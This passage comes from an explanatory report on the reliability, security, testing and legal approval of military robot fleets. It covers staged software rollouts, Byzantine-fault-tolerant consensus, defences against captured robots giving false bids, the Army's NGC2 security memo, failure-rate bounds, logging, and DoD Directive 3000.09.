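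Staging also delays repairs. If the update closes a security gap, 17 boats remain vulnerable for two more days. A fault that appears only when all 30 boats are communicating, such as the overload in the April tests, may escape the first two stages. During the rollout, the fleet also runs two versions that may not work properly together. The trading firm Knight Capital had this problem in 2012, when it installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old program, which the new orders set running. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Engineers should therefore test the two versions running together, as well as the process of returning to the old one.

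With software diversity, the fleet permanently runs two different programs. Suppose 15 boats run program A and 15 run program B, and each program has an independent 1% chance of a fault that stops all its boats. Compared with running one program on all 30 boats, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls from 1% to 0.01%. However, the chance of losing at least 15 boats rises from 1% to almost 2%, because either program can fail. Diversity therefore makes sense if 15 boats can complete the mission, but not if it needs 20.

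Using two programs from different suppliers is also expensive, because the military must pay for both, test both and make them exchange messages correctly. It cannot assume that their faults will be independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain, partly because some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone. Two suppliers who receive the same vague requirement may also misunderstand it in the same way.

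Limits stored on each robot, like the area limits described earlier, also protect against unforeseen faults, provided that a small, separate program enforces them regardless of the main software's commands. However, they also block unusual but correct orders. If someone needs help across the river, the commander will have to change the limit first, and making it quick to change also makes it easier to make a mistake.

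The limits themselves can contain a shared fault. If headquarters loads the same wrong map into every robot, all of them will follow a boundary in the wrong place. The June accident shows that a limit can also be impossible to obey. Engineers should test what the robot does when it can't keep its distance, or when two limits conflict.

The simplest precaution is to activate the fleet group by group. If the Navy had started five boats in May and checked them before starting more, its crews might have had only five to tow. The fault would probably have appeared in the first group if all the boats had the same configuration, but that isn't certain. Starting thirty boats in six groups, ten minutes apart, takes 50 minutes, and by then the first group has used 50 minutes of fuel. An enemy could also attack the first five boats before the others arrived.

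Sometimes a good launch order removes most of this delay. Under the survey's MinSum plan, R3 has the longest trip. If it leaves first, the supervisor can watch it for up to five minutes before launching R1 and R2, and all three will still arrive by minute 10. Waiting the full five minutes delays the pictures of S1 and S2 by the same amount, so a commander who needs to see the clinic at S2 first might still prefer to launch all three together.

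## Guarding the fleet against false messages and captured robots

The shared faults in the previous section were accidents, but an enemy can cause some of the same failures deliberately, at the worst moment. A defender has to work out which part of the fleet can no longer be trusted, because a remedy for one kind of failure may not fix another. Encrypting a message, for example, doesn't stop an enemy from jamming it.

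| Failure | Example from the survey mission | How much of the fleet it can affect | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked messages | R2 never receives R1's claim to S1 | Robots in the jammed area, or all of them if they share one link | Repeated messages, a second link, lost-link rules |
| Forged messages | R2 accepts a cancellation that the commander never sent | Every robot that accepts the message | Authentication |
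| False position data | R2 photographs a building 300 metres from S1 | Every robot in the area that uses the same satellite signal | A second, different way of finding position |
| Captured or faulty robot with valid credentials | R3 claims S1 and never goes | That robot, and every task it can claim | Limited credentials, checks on bids and finished work |
| Compromised central system | The planner sends all three robots to the wrong places | The whole fleet | Limits stored on each robot, a separate stop channel |

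Blocked messages have the same effects as the ordinary message loss discussed earlier, but a jammer can make those effects last a whole mission. If R2 receives false position data, it will wrongly report S1 as done, even though its software may be working correctly.

### Why an auction depends on honest bidders

Engineers call a robot honest if it follows the rules and reports its data unchanged. In an auction, each robot calculates its own score and the others accept it, which assumes that every robot is honest. *Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024) describes one such auction and states that the sensors are noisy, "but the robots are honest".

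Suppose R3 reports a score of 19 for S1, when its correct score is 12, and then never goes there.

| Round | R1 bids | R2 bids | R3 bids | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 for S1 | 15 for S1 | 19 for S1 | R3 takes S1 |
| 2 | 15 for S2 | 11 for S2 | – | R1 takes S2 |
| 3 | – | 8 for S3 | – | R2 takes S3 |

No robot inspects S1, yet the reported scores add up to 42, more than the 40 of the best honest plan. The real total is 23. Every site also has exactly one owner, so a screen that checks for duplicates and gaps will show nothing wrong.

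A broken sensor could cause the same result. If it placed R3 one minute from S1 instead of eight, R3 would bid 19, fly for a minute and photograph the wrong spot. The other robots would receive the same bid that a captured robot would send, so the fleet needs a defence that works whatever the cause.

The auction's own rules protect the false bid. In Lott and Honary's version, a message that releases a site can't erase a stronger competing claim. This rule stops old messages from cancelling good bids, but it also prevents R1's bid of 16 from displacing R3's false bid of 19.

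One defence is to calculate the highest bid a robot could honestly make. R3 started eight minutes from S1, so any bid it made for S1 above 12 at launch must be wrong. This check works only if the other robots know R3's position from a source besides R3's own reports.

The fleet can also put a time limit on claims. A robot that bids a score of 19 is promising to arrive at minute 1. If nobody has confirmed R3's arrival by minute 2, the software can reopen S1 and bar R3 from bidding for it again. R1 could then fly on from S2 and reach S1 at minute 10. R2 reaches S3 at minute 12, so the survey would finish no later than under the honest auction, though the pictures of S1 would arrive six minutes later.

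### Byzantine faults and resilient consensus

A robot with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including giving different information to different robots, whereas a robot that crashes goes silent. R3 might tell R1 that it is going to S1 and tell R2 that it is going to S3. Each message looks normal, and the contradiction appears only when R1 and R2 compare them.

The term "Byzantine fault" comes from "The Byzantine Generals Problem", a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The paper proves that three generals can't reliably agree if one is a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Signatures make agreement possible because two robots could then show each other the contradictory messages a third had sent them.

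Resilient consensus is a way for honest robots to agree on a number despite such faults. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) defines it as requiring the honest robots' values to converge and to stay within a range set by those robots' starting values. In the usual method, each robot discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest. F is the number of bad neighbours the robot must tolerate.

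Suppose five robots estimate the wind speed as 6, 7, 7, 8 and a false 40 metres per second. The plain average is 13.6. With F = 1, a robot whose own value is 7 discards the 40 and the 6, then averages 7, 7 and 8 to get about 7.3. After one round, the four honest robots all hold values between 7 and 7.4. The bad robot can still influence the result, but can't push it outside the honest range of 6 to 8.

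Trimming needs a network with enough links in the right places. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) explain in *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* that ordinary connectivity is an inadequate measure of this. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) credits LeBlanc's group with its replacement, network robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside that group. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), trimming works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest robot has more than F bad neighbours.

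To tolerate one bad robot, the network must therefore be 3-robust. Five robots that can all communicate with each other meet this condition, but the survey's three robots do not. The condition can't be relaxed to 2F-robustness, because some 2F-robust networks fail (*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, 2022).

Robots in a network with many links can still fail to agree, even when all of them are honest. For example, two groups of five robots could be linked so that each robot communicates with everyone in its own group and with one robot in the other. An enemy would have to remove at least five robots to split this network. But if one group starts with the value 0 and the other with 10, each robot discards the only value that differs from its own, so the groups never agree.

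Trimming works for averaging the wind readings because they all measure the same thing, so a value far from the rest is probably wrong. But each bid describes a different robot, and the highest one wins the auction. R1's correct bid of 15 is the highest for S2, and discarding it would give the site to R3, which needs two minutes longer. Even if every bid were correct, trimming would reject the best bidder for every site. Trimming could still help earlier, if several robots measured R3's position, trimmed their measurements and calculated R3's score from the result.

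### One bad robot among 36

*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage untrustworthy robots do to a central planner. The study simulated a pickup-and-delivery fleet on a map of 1,026 San Francisco intersections, with demand based on real taxi records. The fleet had 35 honest robots, about the minimum that could keep up with the work. The results are averages over 100 runs of two simulated days each.

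Adding a single robot that reported false positions and never did its jobs made the fleet fall steadily further behind. The robot made up less than 3% of the fleet, but the planner kept assigning it work that other robots could have done. When its false positions were closer to its true ones, the robot was harder to detect and still did damage.

The proposed remedy is a monitor that combines two kinds of evidence. It compares each robot's reported position with an independent reference, using patterns from real satellite-spoofing data, and it records which robots complete their jobs. If either kind of evidence is strong, the monitor permanently removes the robot. If the evidence is unclear, the robot stays in service but is treated as a suspect.

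Position checks caught some bad robots sooner, while work records caught those that misreported their positions by too little to stand out. Using both left the fewest bad robots active and gave the lowest cost, but it occasionally removed an honest robot, which work records alone never did in that comparison.

But work records take time to build up. With the weights in the paper, a robot that never completed a job would need about 32 marks against it before the fleet removed it on this evidence alone. A fleet with three sites to inspect will never collect that many marks, so it has to rely on position checks and on confirming each site.

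Removing the bad robots didn't always repair the damage. When the planner planned only ten minutes ahead, cancellations could keep rising after the monitor had removed those robots, while longer horizons let cancellations level off. Spare capacity also made it easier to clear the backlog, as a run with 49 honest robots showed.

The simulation could calculate position errors from each robot's true location, which a real fleet doesn't know. If a real fleet checks positions against a reference that uses the same satellite signal as the robots, false position data will make both wrong. Congestion or a failed radio can also make an uncompromised robot look uncooperative. Francos and colleagues didn't test robots that do only some of their jobs, or an attack on the central monitor, which could cause uncompromised robots to be removed from the plan.

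### Checking that the work was done

R3 could also falsely report that it had inspected S1. The fleet should mark a site as done only with evidence, such as a picture that matches earlier images of the site. A second robot can provide better evidence, but sending one to every site doubles the number of visits.

Rechecking a random sample of sites takes less work than rechecking them all, and it works well on long missions. If the fleet rechecks 20% of sites, it has a 20% chance of catching a robot that files one false report, but an 89% chance of catching one that files ten. On a mission with only three sites, rechecking all of them makes more sense.

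Robots can also report on each other. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) proposes a shared blocklist built from robots' accusations. A captured robot could accuse honest ones, so blocking a robot should require more accusers than the number of bad robots the fleet expects. In the survey, R1 and R2 would both have to accuse R3 before it was blocked.

### Credentials that limit the damage

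Authentication lets a robot check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver rejects the message if the code doesn't match. A serial number or time inside the message stops a robot from acting on an old order again. Authentication is the main defence against forged messages, but it uses radio capacity. A common type of digital signature adds 64 bytes to a message, which may be more than the bid takes up.

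If the whole fleet shares one key, anyone who captures R3 and extracts the key can send messages in any robot's name. If each robot has its own signing key, R3's key works only for messages in R3's name, and headquarters can cancel it. Every robot must then learn of the cancellation, which is as difficult as withdrawing a task over a broken link. Making keys expire after an hour limits how long a stolen key remains usable, but it also locks out any uncaptured robot that has been out of contact for longer.

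A valid signature doesn't make a message true, and R3's bid of 19 would pass the signature check. Credentials should therefore limit what each sender can do. DoD CIO's *Brilliant at the Basics*, Pentagon guidance for defence contractors, calls for verifying all users and connected devices and giving each only the access it needs ("least privilege"). R3 needs to bid and to report its own position and work, but not to cancel another robot's task or change the area limits.

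This conflicts with the succession rules discussed earlier. If any robot may have to take over as planner, every robot must carry credentials to command the others, and an enemy could obtain them by capturing just one. Restricting succession to two or three robots reduces that danger but leaves the fleet with fewer replacements.

A compromised planner might also withhold an order to stop. The separate stop receiver described in the previous section therefore needs its own key, which headquarters should keep on a device outside the planner. The key should authorise only a stop, so that anyone who stole it could halt the fleet but not redirect it. Restarting the fleet would still require the ordinary command link.

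The receiver should reject any stop command with an invalid code, or an enemy could halt the fleet at will. It can be less strict about the command's timestamp, because if a robot's clock is 30 seconds wrong, ignoring a real stop order is usually worse than obeying a slightly old one. Obeying an old order is riskier when stopping is itself dangerous, as with boats that would drift into a shipping lane.

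### The Army's "very high risk" prototype

A compromised central system is the hardest failure to contain, because its orders carry valid credentials and reach every robot. Robots that divide tasks among themselves are still exposed, since they receive software, maps and cryptographic keys from a central source. Limits stored on the robots can block some harmful orders, but only if the central system can't change those limits.

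In 2025, the US Army found serious weaknesses in one such system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and its applications now include drone operations. Anduril leads the team that built the prototype under a $100 million contract. The system's core is Anduril's Lattice software, which also ran the drone boats that idled in May 2025.

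In a memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, called for treating it as "very high risk". According to Reuters' report, carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

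Chiulli thought an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. Collins (2025) reports in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that the memo also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. For a fleet, the missing log would be as serious as the open access, because investigators couldn't tell whether a commander, a careless user or an intruder had sent a bad order.

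Anduril replied that the memo was outdated and that normal development had already addressed the problems. Palantir, a partner in the project, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which doesn't answer the findings about access and outside applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities.

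Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, replied that the company had turned on features that Lattice already had but the initial prototype did not use, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). The article also reports Army Under Secretary Mike Obadal's complaint that officials should have raised the concerns in conversation instead of in a memo. Luckey's explanation is plausible, but it confirms that the prototype had lacked those protections. Obadal may be right that talking is faster, but a written finding gives later reviewers something to check the repairs against.

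The Army has since described stricter controls. By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and officials said each went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) adds that the Army had excluded vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements. During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

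These measures address the memo's complaint about unassessed software. There is less evidence about access. Soldiers now log in once instead of repeatedly typing long passwords, and further controls run in the background, but Axios doesn't report a new vulnerability count or whether anyone has retested the limits on what each user can open.

The Army also tested the platform under cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats during its Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline*. In October, Anduril won a five-year deal worth up to $1.8 billion to extend NGC2 to more units, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*.

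Later that month the Army launched Project Gatekeeper, which is meant to speed up security approval for vendors' software across the service. Mitchell (2026) writes in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that advanced AI models will soon help with the testing. Faster approval would shorten the wait for security patches, but it could repeat the rush that Chiulli criticised if the checks become less thorough.

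## Testing the fleet and deciding whether it may be used

A fleet that passes its security checks may still do its job badly or do something the law forbids. Before it goes into service, somebody has to judge both risks, largely from test results. Their value depends on how much of the fleet was real rather than simulated, how many times each test was run, and whether the faults people feared could have appeared in the tests.

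### Seven stages of testing

Testers can begin with the assignment software alone, then add real robots, increase their number and introduce failures. The early tests are easy enough to repeat thousands of times. Later tests are closer to a real mission, but a single run may take days to prepare.

| Stage | What the testers do | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
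| Allocator alone | Feed it thousands of tables of travel times | It assigns tasks correctly from correct data | Whether its data will be correct |
| Simulation | Fly whole missions in software, with breakdowns and new sites | The rules work together in the conditions simulated | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Simulation with real robots | Connect a few real robots to many simulated ones | Real computers can handle a large fleet's data | Crowding in the air, on roads and on the radio |
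| Small field group | Send three robots to three real sites | Navigation, cameras and batteries work outdoors | Faults that need many robots |
| Full fleet | Launch every robot on a complete mission | Launch, recovery and radio capacity are adequate at full size | Rare faults, since few such missions are affordable |
| Degraded links | Jam signals, drop messages and falsify positions | Lost-link rules and stop commands work under those conditions | An enemy who tries something else |
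| Operator under load | Have soldiers run a long mission that contains planted errors | Those soldiers catch a measured share of the errors | Soldiers with less training or less sleep |

The allocator is the easiest part to test thoroughly. Six robots and six sites allow 720 one-to-one allocations, few enough for a computer to check them all. Testers can therefore give a central planner 10,000 random tables and require the best allocation every time. An auction isn't guaranteed to find the best allocation, so they would check instead that no site is assigned to two robots and that the total score never falls below half the best possible. The tables should include awkward cases, such as tied travel times or a site that no robot can reach.

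Testers should check a simulation against some real flights. If the simulator always has R2 reach S1 in 5 minutes, but the real robot takes anywhere from 5 to 8, the simulated missions will contain almost none of the late arrivals that cause trouble. They should then correct the simulator and repeat the runs before counting the results.

The last two stages should at some point take place together, because operators are often busiest when the network is failing, as the OFFSET exercise showed. Separate tests, one with a rested engineer on bad links and another with a busy soldier on a perfect network, would miss that combination.

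### Faults that appear only in a group

Suppose each survey robot hovers whenever another robot comes within 20 metres, and moves on once the other has gone. A robot flying alone will pass every test of this rule because it never has to wait. But two robots that meet near S1 will both hover, each waiting for the other to leave, until their batteries run low.

Other faults appear only above a certain number of robots. Suppose a radio channel carries 100 messages a second, and each robot sends one message a second to every other robot. Ten robots send 90 messages a second, so testers using ten robots will see no overload. Eleven robots send 110, and thirty send 870. Testers should therefore add robots in steps and, if possible, test more than the commander plans to use.

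Testers cannot try every combination of conditions the robots in a fleet might be in. If each robot can be working, returning, stopped or out of contact, three robots have 64 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion billion. Testers have to choose the dangerous ones, such as several robots losing contact while exchanging tasks. The Department of Defense acknowledges the problem in its policy on autonomous weapons, which requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior".

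### Three hundred flights or three missions

A run of successes limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but it can't show that the rate is zero. Suppose the probability of failure in each trial is p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

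For large n, this is close to 3 divided by n.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. A fleet that flew every day at that rate would fail three or four times a year. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%, and the testers would need a total of 473 trials, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

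Suppose 100 robots fly three missions without a failure. A supplier can truthfully report 300 successful flights. If motors fail independently, those flights count as 300 trials for motor failure, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% per flight. But a bad configuration that stops the whole fleet has been tested only three times, once per mission, so the bound for that fault is 63% per mission. A fault that occurred on 63% of missions would still have a 5% chance of not occurring in any of the three.

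Lowering the bound for a shared fault to 1% would take about 300 missions, or 30,000 flights, which few buyers could afford. But some shared faults can appear without a flight. If a bad configuration shows up when the robots start, testers can start the whole fleet on the ground 20 times a day and complete 300 starts in three working weeks. These tests wouldn't reveal a fault that depends on movement or distance.

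Testers can also overcount their trials by repeating the same one. A simulation run 300 times with the same layout and random numbers produces the same result 300 times. Three real missions on the same sunny afternoon count as one trial of anything that depends on heat or the date. After a software update, earlier trials are evidence only about faults that the update couldn't have affected.

By the same arithmetic, a supervisor who correctly refuses all 20 planted requests could still miss up to 14% of such requests in the long run. That figure applies only to this supervisor under similar conditions.

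The 63% figure is a bound rather than an estimate, and it leaves out what engineers know about the design. If the stop circuit has its own power supply, receiver and program, the chance of losing it together with the main software may be far lower. But the buyer's confidence then depends on the two circuits being separate, and someone should check that too.

### What the log must hold

Testers need a log to find the cause of a failure, and investigators need the same kind of log after a real mission. The log should let someone who wasn't there work out who ordered what.

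| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did the commander ask for? | The commander's identity, the original words, and the fields that software made from them |
| What did the planner know? | Travel times, positions and limits, each with its source and age |
| Who approved the plan? | A name, a time, the plan's version number and what the screen showed |
| Why did a robot change its task? | The event that caused the change, the bids or travel times used, and the software version |
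| Did an order arrive? | A serial number for each message, with times of sending, receipt and acknowledgement |
| Who could have stopped it? | Who was on duty, the state of the links, and every veto or stop command, including those that failed |

Recorded times are useful only if the investigator can compare the clocks. Suppose headquarters records that it cancelled S3 at 14:04:00, and R3 records that it began its final approach at 14:03:40. R3 seems to have started before the cancellation, but if its clock was 30 seconds slow, it started ten seconds afterwards, and the investigator has to ask whether the order reached it. Robots should therefore compare clocks regularly and record the differences.

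If 100 robots each record ten events a second, at 200 bytes per event, together they produce 720 megabytes an hour. That fits easily on a memory card but might overload the fleet's radios. Each robot can keep the full record on board and send only orders and task changes to headquarters and one other robot, so that a crash doesn't destroy the entries that matter most. One copy should be stored where the planner can't change it, in case an intruder takes over the planner.

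The log should also identify the software and how engineers made it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test software. AI-written tests need the same or similar review as tests written by people. That review matters because a model that writes both the allocator and its tests may put the same misunderstanding into both.

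### The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

The American policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, exempts unarmed platforms, so the survey fleet could fly without any of the reviews described here. The directive would apply if the same robots were armed.

Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them on its own after someone has switched it on, even if a supervisor can still override it. The operator of a semi-autonomous system must select its targets, either individually or as a specific group, such as one particular flotilla. A weapon that picks its own targets from a class, such as "all boats of this type", is autonomous. Just Security, a law and policy website, complains that people routinely confuse such categories.

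With either kind, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise the judgement earlier, when choosing the weapon, the area and the time. This lets one policy cover both a defensive system with seconds to react and a drone that circles for an hour. But a reviewer can't tell from the phrase alone how much judgement is enough.

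Britain's equivalent phrase is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which also lacks an agreed definition. A strict but workable reading for a fleet requires the responsible person to know what the robots may do and where, to have the time and information to judge those actions, and to be able to stop them. The supervisor with 18 seconds for each of 200 hourly requests provides some oversight, but would probably fail that test.

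Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The first review mainly covers the design and the plans for testing. The second checks that the tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves, that someone will monitor it in service, and that lawyers have completed their review.

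Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or other vehicles by engaging objects rather than people. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. After the initial operational tests, any change requires further tests to check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. A change in how the system moves between operating states may require a new test of the whole system. In a fleet, a rule that lets R1 take over as planner would be such a change.

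A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The list does not include the number of machines, so a service could argue that going from ten robots to a hundred with the same software needs no new review, although the radio example shows that adding an eleventh robot can change how the group behaves. The directive separately requires monitoring for changes that call for more testing. That requirement might cover the increase, but only if somebody treats a larger fleet as a change to the system's design or surroundings.

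### Waivers, a revision and a smaller test office

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. As written, the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. Outsiders can hardly tell how often deputy secretaries have granted one. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that implied that either no programme had needed the review or any that did had received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous, and DefenseScoop (2026) found that the department would say little about how it applies the directive.

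ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The secretary would have to give the reason, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver was expected to last. The notice could include a classified annex, so the committees might learn much more than the public.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and requires yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should first check that it is still in force.

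People disagree about whether faster approval makes the weapons less safe. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also calls for rigorous testing, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rushed revision could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in countries that host them. A host country might then close its bases to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke such an accident by tampering with a hastily fielded system. The letter gives no example of such an accident, but the incentive it describes is plausible. Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to civilian harm.

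Targeting doctrine is moving toward more autonomy. According to NDTV, the unpublished April 2026 revision mentioned earlier says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The revision acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

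Fewer people now check the tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the organisations that buy weapons, approves operational test plans for the largest programmes and any others placed under the office's oversight. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its earlier size, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The cut may do little harm if he is right, but large fleets need more test missions and more people to examine the results.

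New organisations are taking on some of the testing. National Law Review lists the portfolio manager's office as responsible for developmental testing, in which engineers check a system against its requirements. Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare is to handle training, deployment and operational testing, in which ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions. The Senate's proposed robotics command would have its own authority for operational tests. Putting testers beside users makes tests more realistic and corrections faster, but an organisation under pressure to deploy a fleet has a reason to interpret doubtful results generously.

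MeriTalk reports that West and Strasiser promised in an October letter that the department would choose which systems to expand based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. These are a better basis than a sales demonstration, but combat is a poor place to discover a fault that many robots share. Combat results also come too late for the directive's second review, which must happen before fielding, because making a weapon available for combat counts as fielding.

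Monitoring after deployment looks weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

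### Applying the law of armed conflict to a fleet

Existing law covers autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises attackers' main duties, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties bind people, so a commander can't meet them by pointing to the software's approval. The survey fleet makes no attacks, but it can illustrate how each duty becomes harder to meet when robots share work.

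Distinction depends on how well a robot can recognise what it sees, and task allocation can change which robot is looking. If only R1 has a camera good enough to tell a clinic from a warehouse, a planner that minimises only travel time may send R3 instead. Every plan therefore has to meet the required camera quality.

Proportionality compares the civilian harm and the military advantage expected from an attack. In a fleet, small effects that seem acceptable separately can add up. One drone hovering over the clinic at S2 might be a nuisance, while three could keep a rescue helicopter from landing. If each drone evaluates only its own effect, all three may stay. Someone has to set a limit for the whole fleet, and the robots need a way to track their combined effect.

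After launch, an attacker must still cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A person who learns this can act on it only if a stop order reaches the robots in time or their authority to attack expires in time. The rule for what the robots do when they lose contact therefore has legal consequences, even if an engineer chose it for technical reasons.

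States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its directive requires legal reviews when the department buys or modifies such weapons. For a fleet, the review should cover the allocator as well as the drones. Otherwise, an update to the allocator could change what the drones do together without anyone reopening the review.

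The Pentagon has ordered lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Reusing good test data saves time, but the order covers only counter-drone systems. If the Pentagon extended these rules to fleets, it would need to say whether adding robots is a material change.

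Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A robot can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't fit a software error well. But commanders remain responsible for their own orders, and a test report can show what they knew. A commander who launches a fleet after reading that it sometimes resumes cancelled tasks will find it hard to argue that the next such case was unforeseeable. The Cove's article on the subject offers five draft procedures for units to adapt, because official doctrine doesn't yet provide them.

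### Does approving a mission cover later reallocations?

When robots can exchange tasks in flight, the plan a commander approved may last only a few minutes. Lawyers and officers can reasonably disagree about whether the approval still applies.

Those who think a fleet can reassign tasks without new approval can argue that the commander already approved the goal, the limits and the rule for reassigning work. Similarly, a patrol leader doesn't call headquarters before sending a different soldier to a door. Requiring approval for every reassignment would also stop the fleet whenever the communications link failed, which is when reassignment is most useful. The proposal in War on the Rocks to exercise human judgement before deployment is consistent with this view.

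The contrary argument is that a person approves an action because of particular facts, which a reallocation can change. Suppose the commander approves the MinSum plan, under which R1 reaches the clinic at S2 at minute 5. An ambulance is due there at minute 9, and the commander expects R1 to have left by then. R1 breaks down on the way. R2 finishes at S1, takes over S2 and flies there in 5 minutes, arriving at minute 10, just as the crew is unloading patients. The site, the task and the limits are unchanged, but the commander's reason for thinking the visit safe no longer holds.

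An autonomous weapon could act on outdated information, such as a report that a street is empty when people have since entered it. A News points out that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Each reallocation can add to that uncertainty.

Under the directive's definitions, a system can remain semi-autonomous if the operator has selected every target and the robots only exchange those targets among themselves. If the software adds a target from a general class, the system is autonomous and will usually need the senior review. The directive doesn't specify when a new arrival time, route or sensor makes the original approval invalid.

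A practical answer is to record the facts each approval depends on and let the robots exchange tasks only while those facts hold. For example, the commander could approve a visit to S2, up to minute 8, by any robot with a suitable camera. R2 would then need new approval to take over. This only works for facts that someone thought to record, so if the ambulance came early, R1's approved visit would be just as bad.

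### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. States still have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

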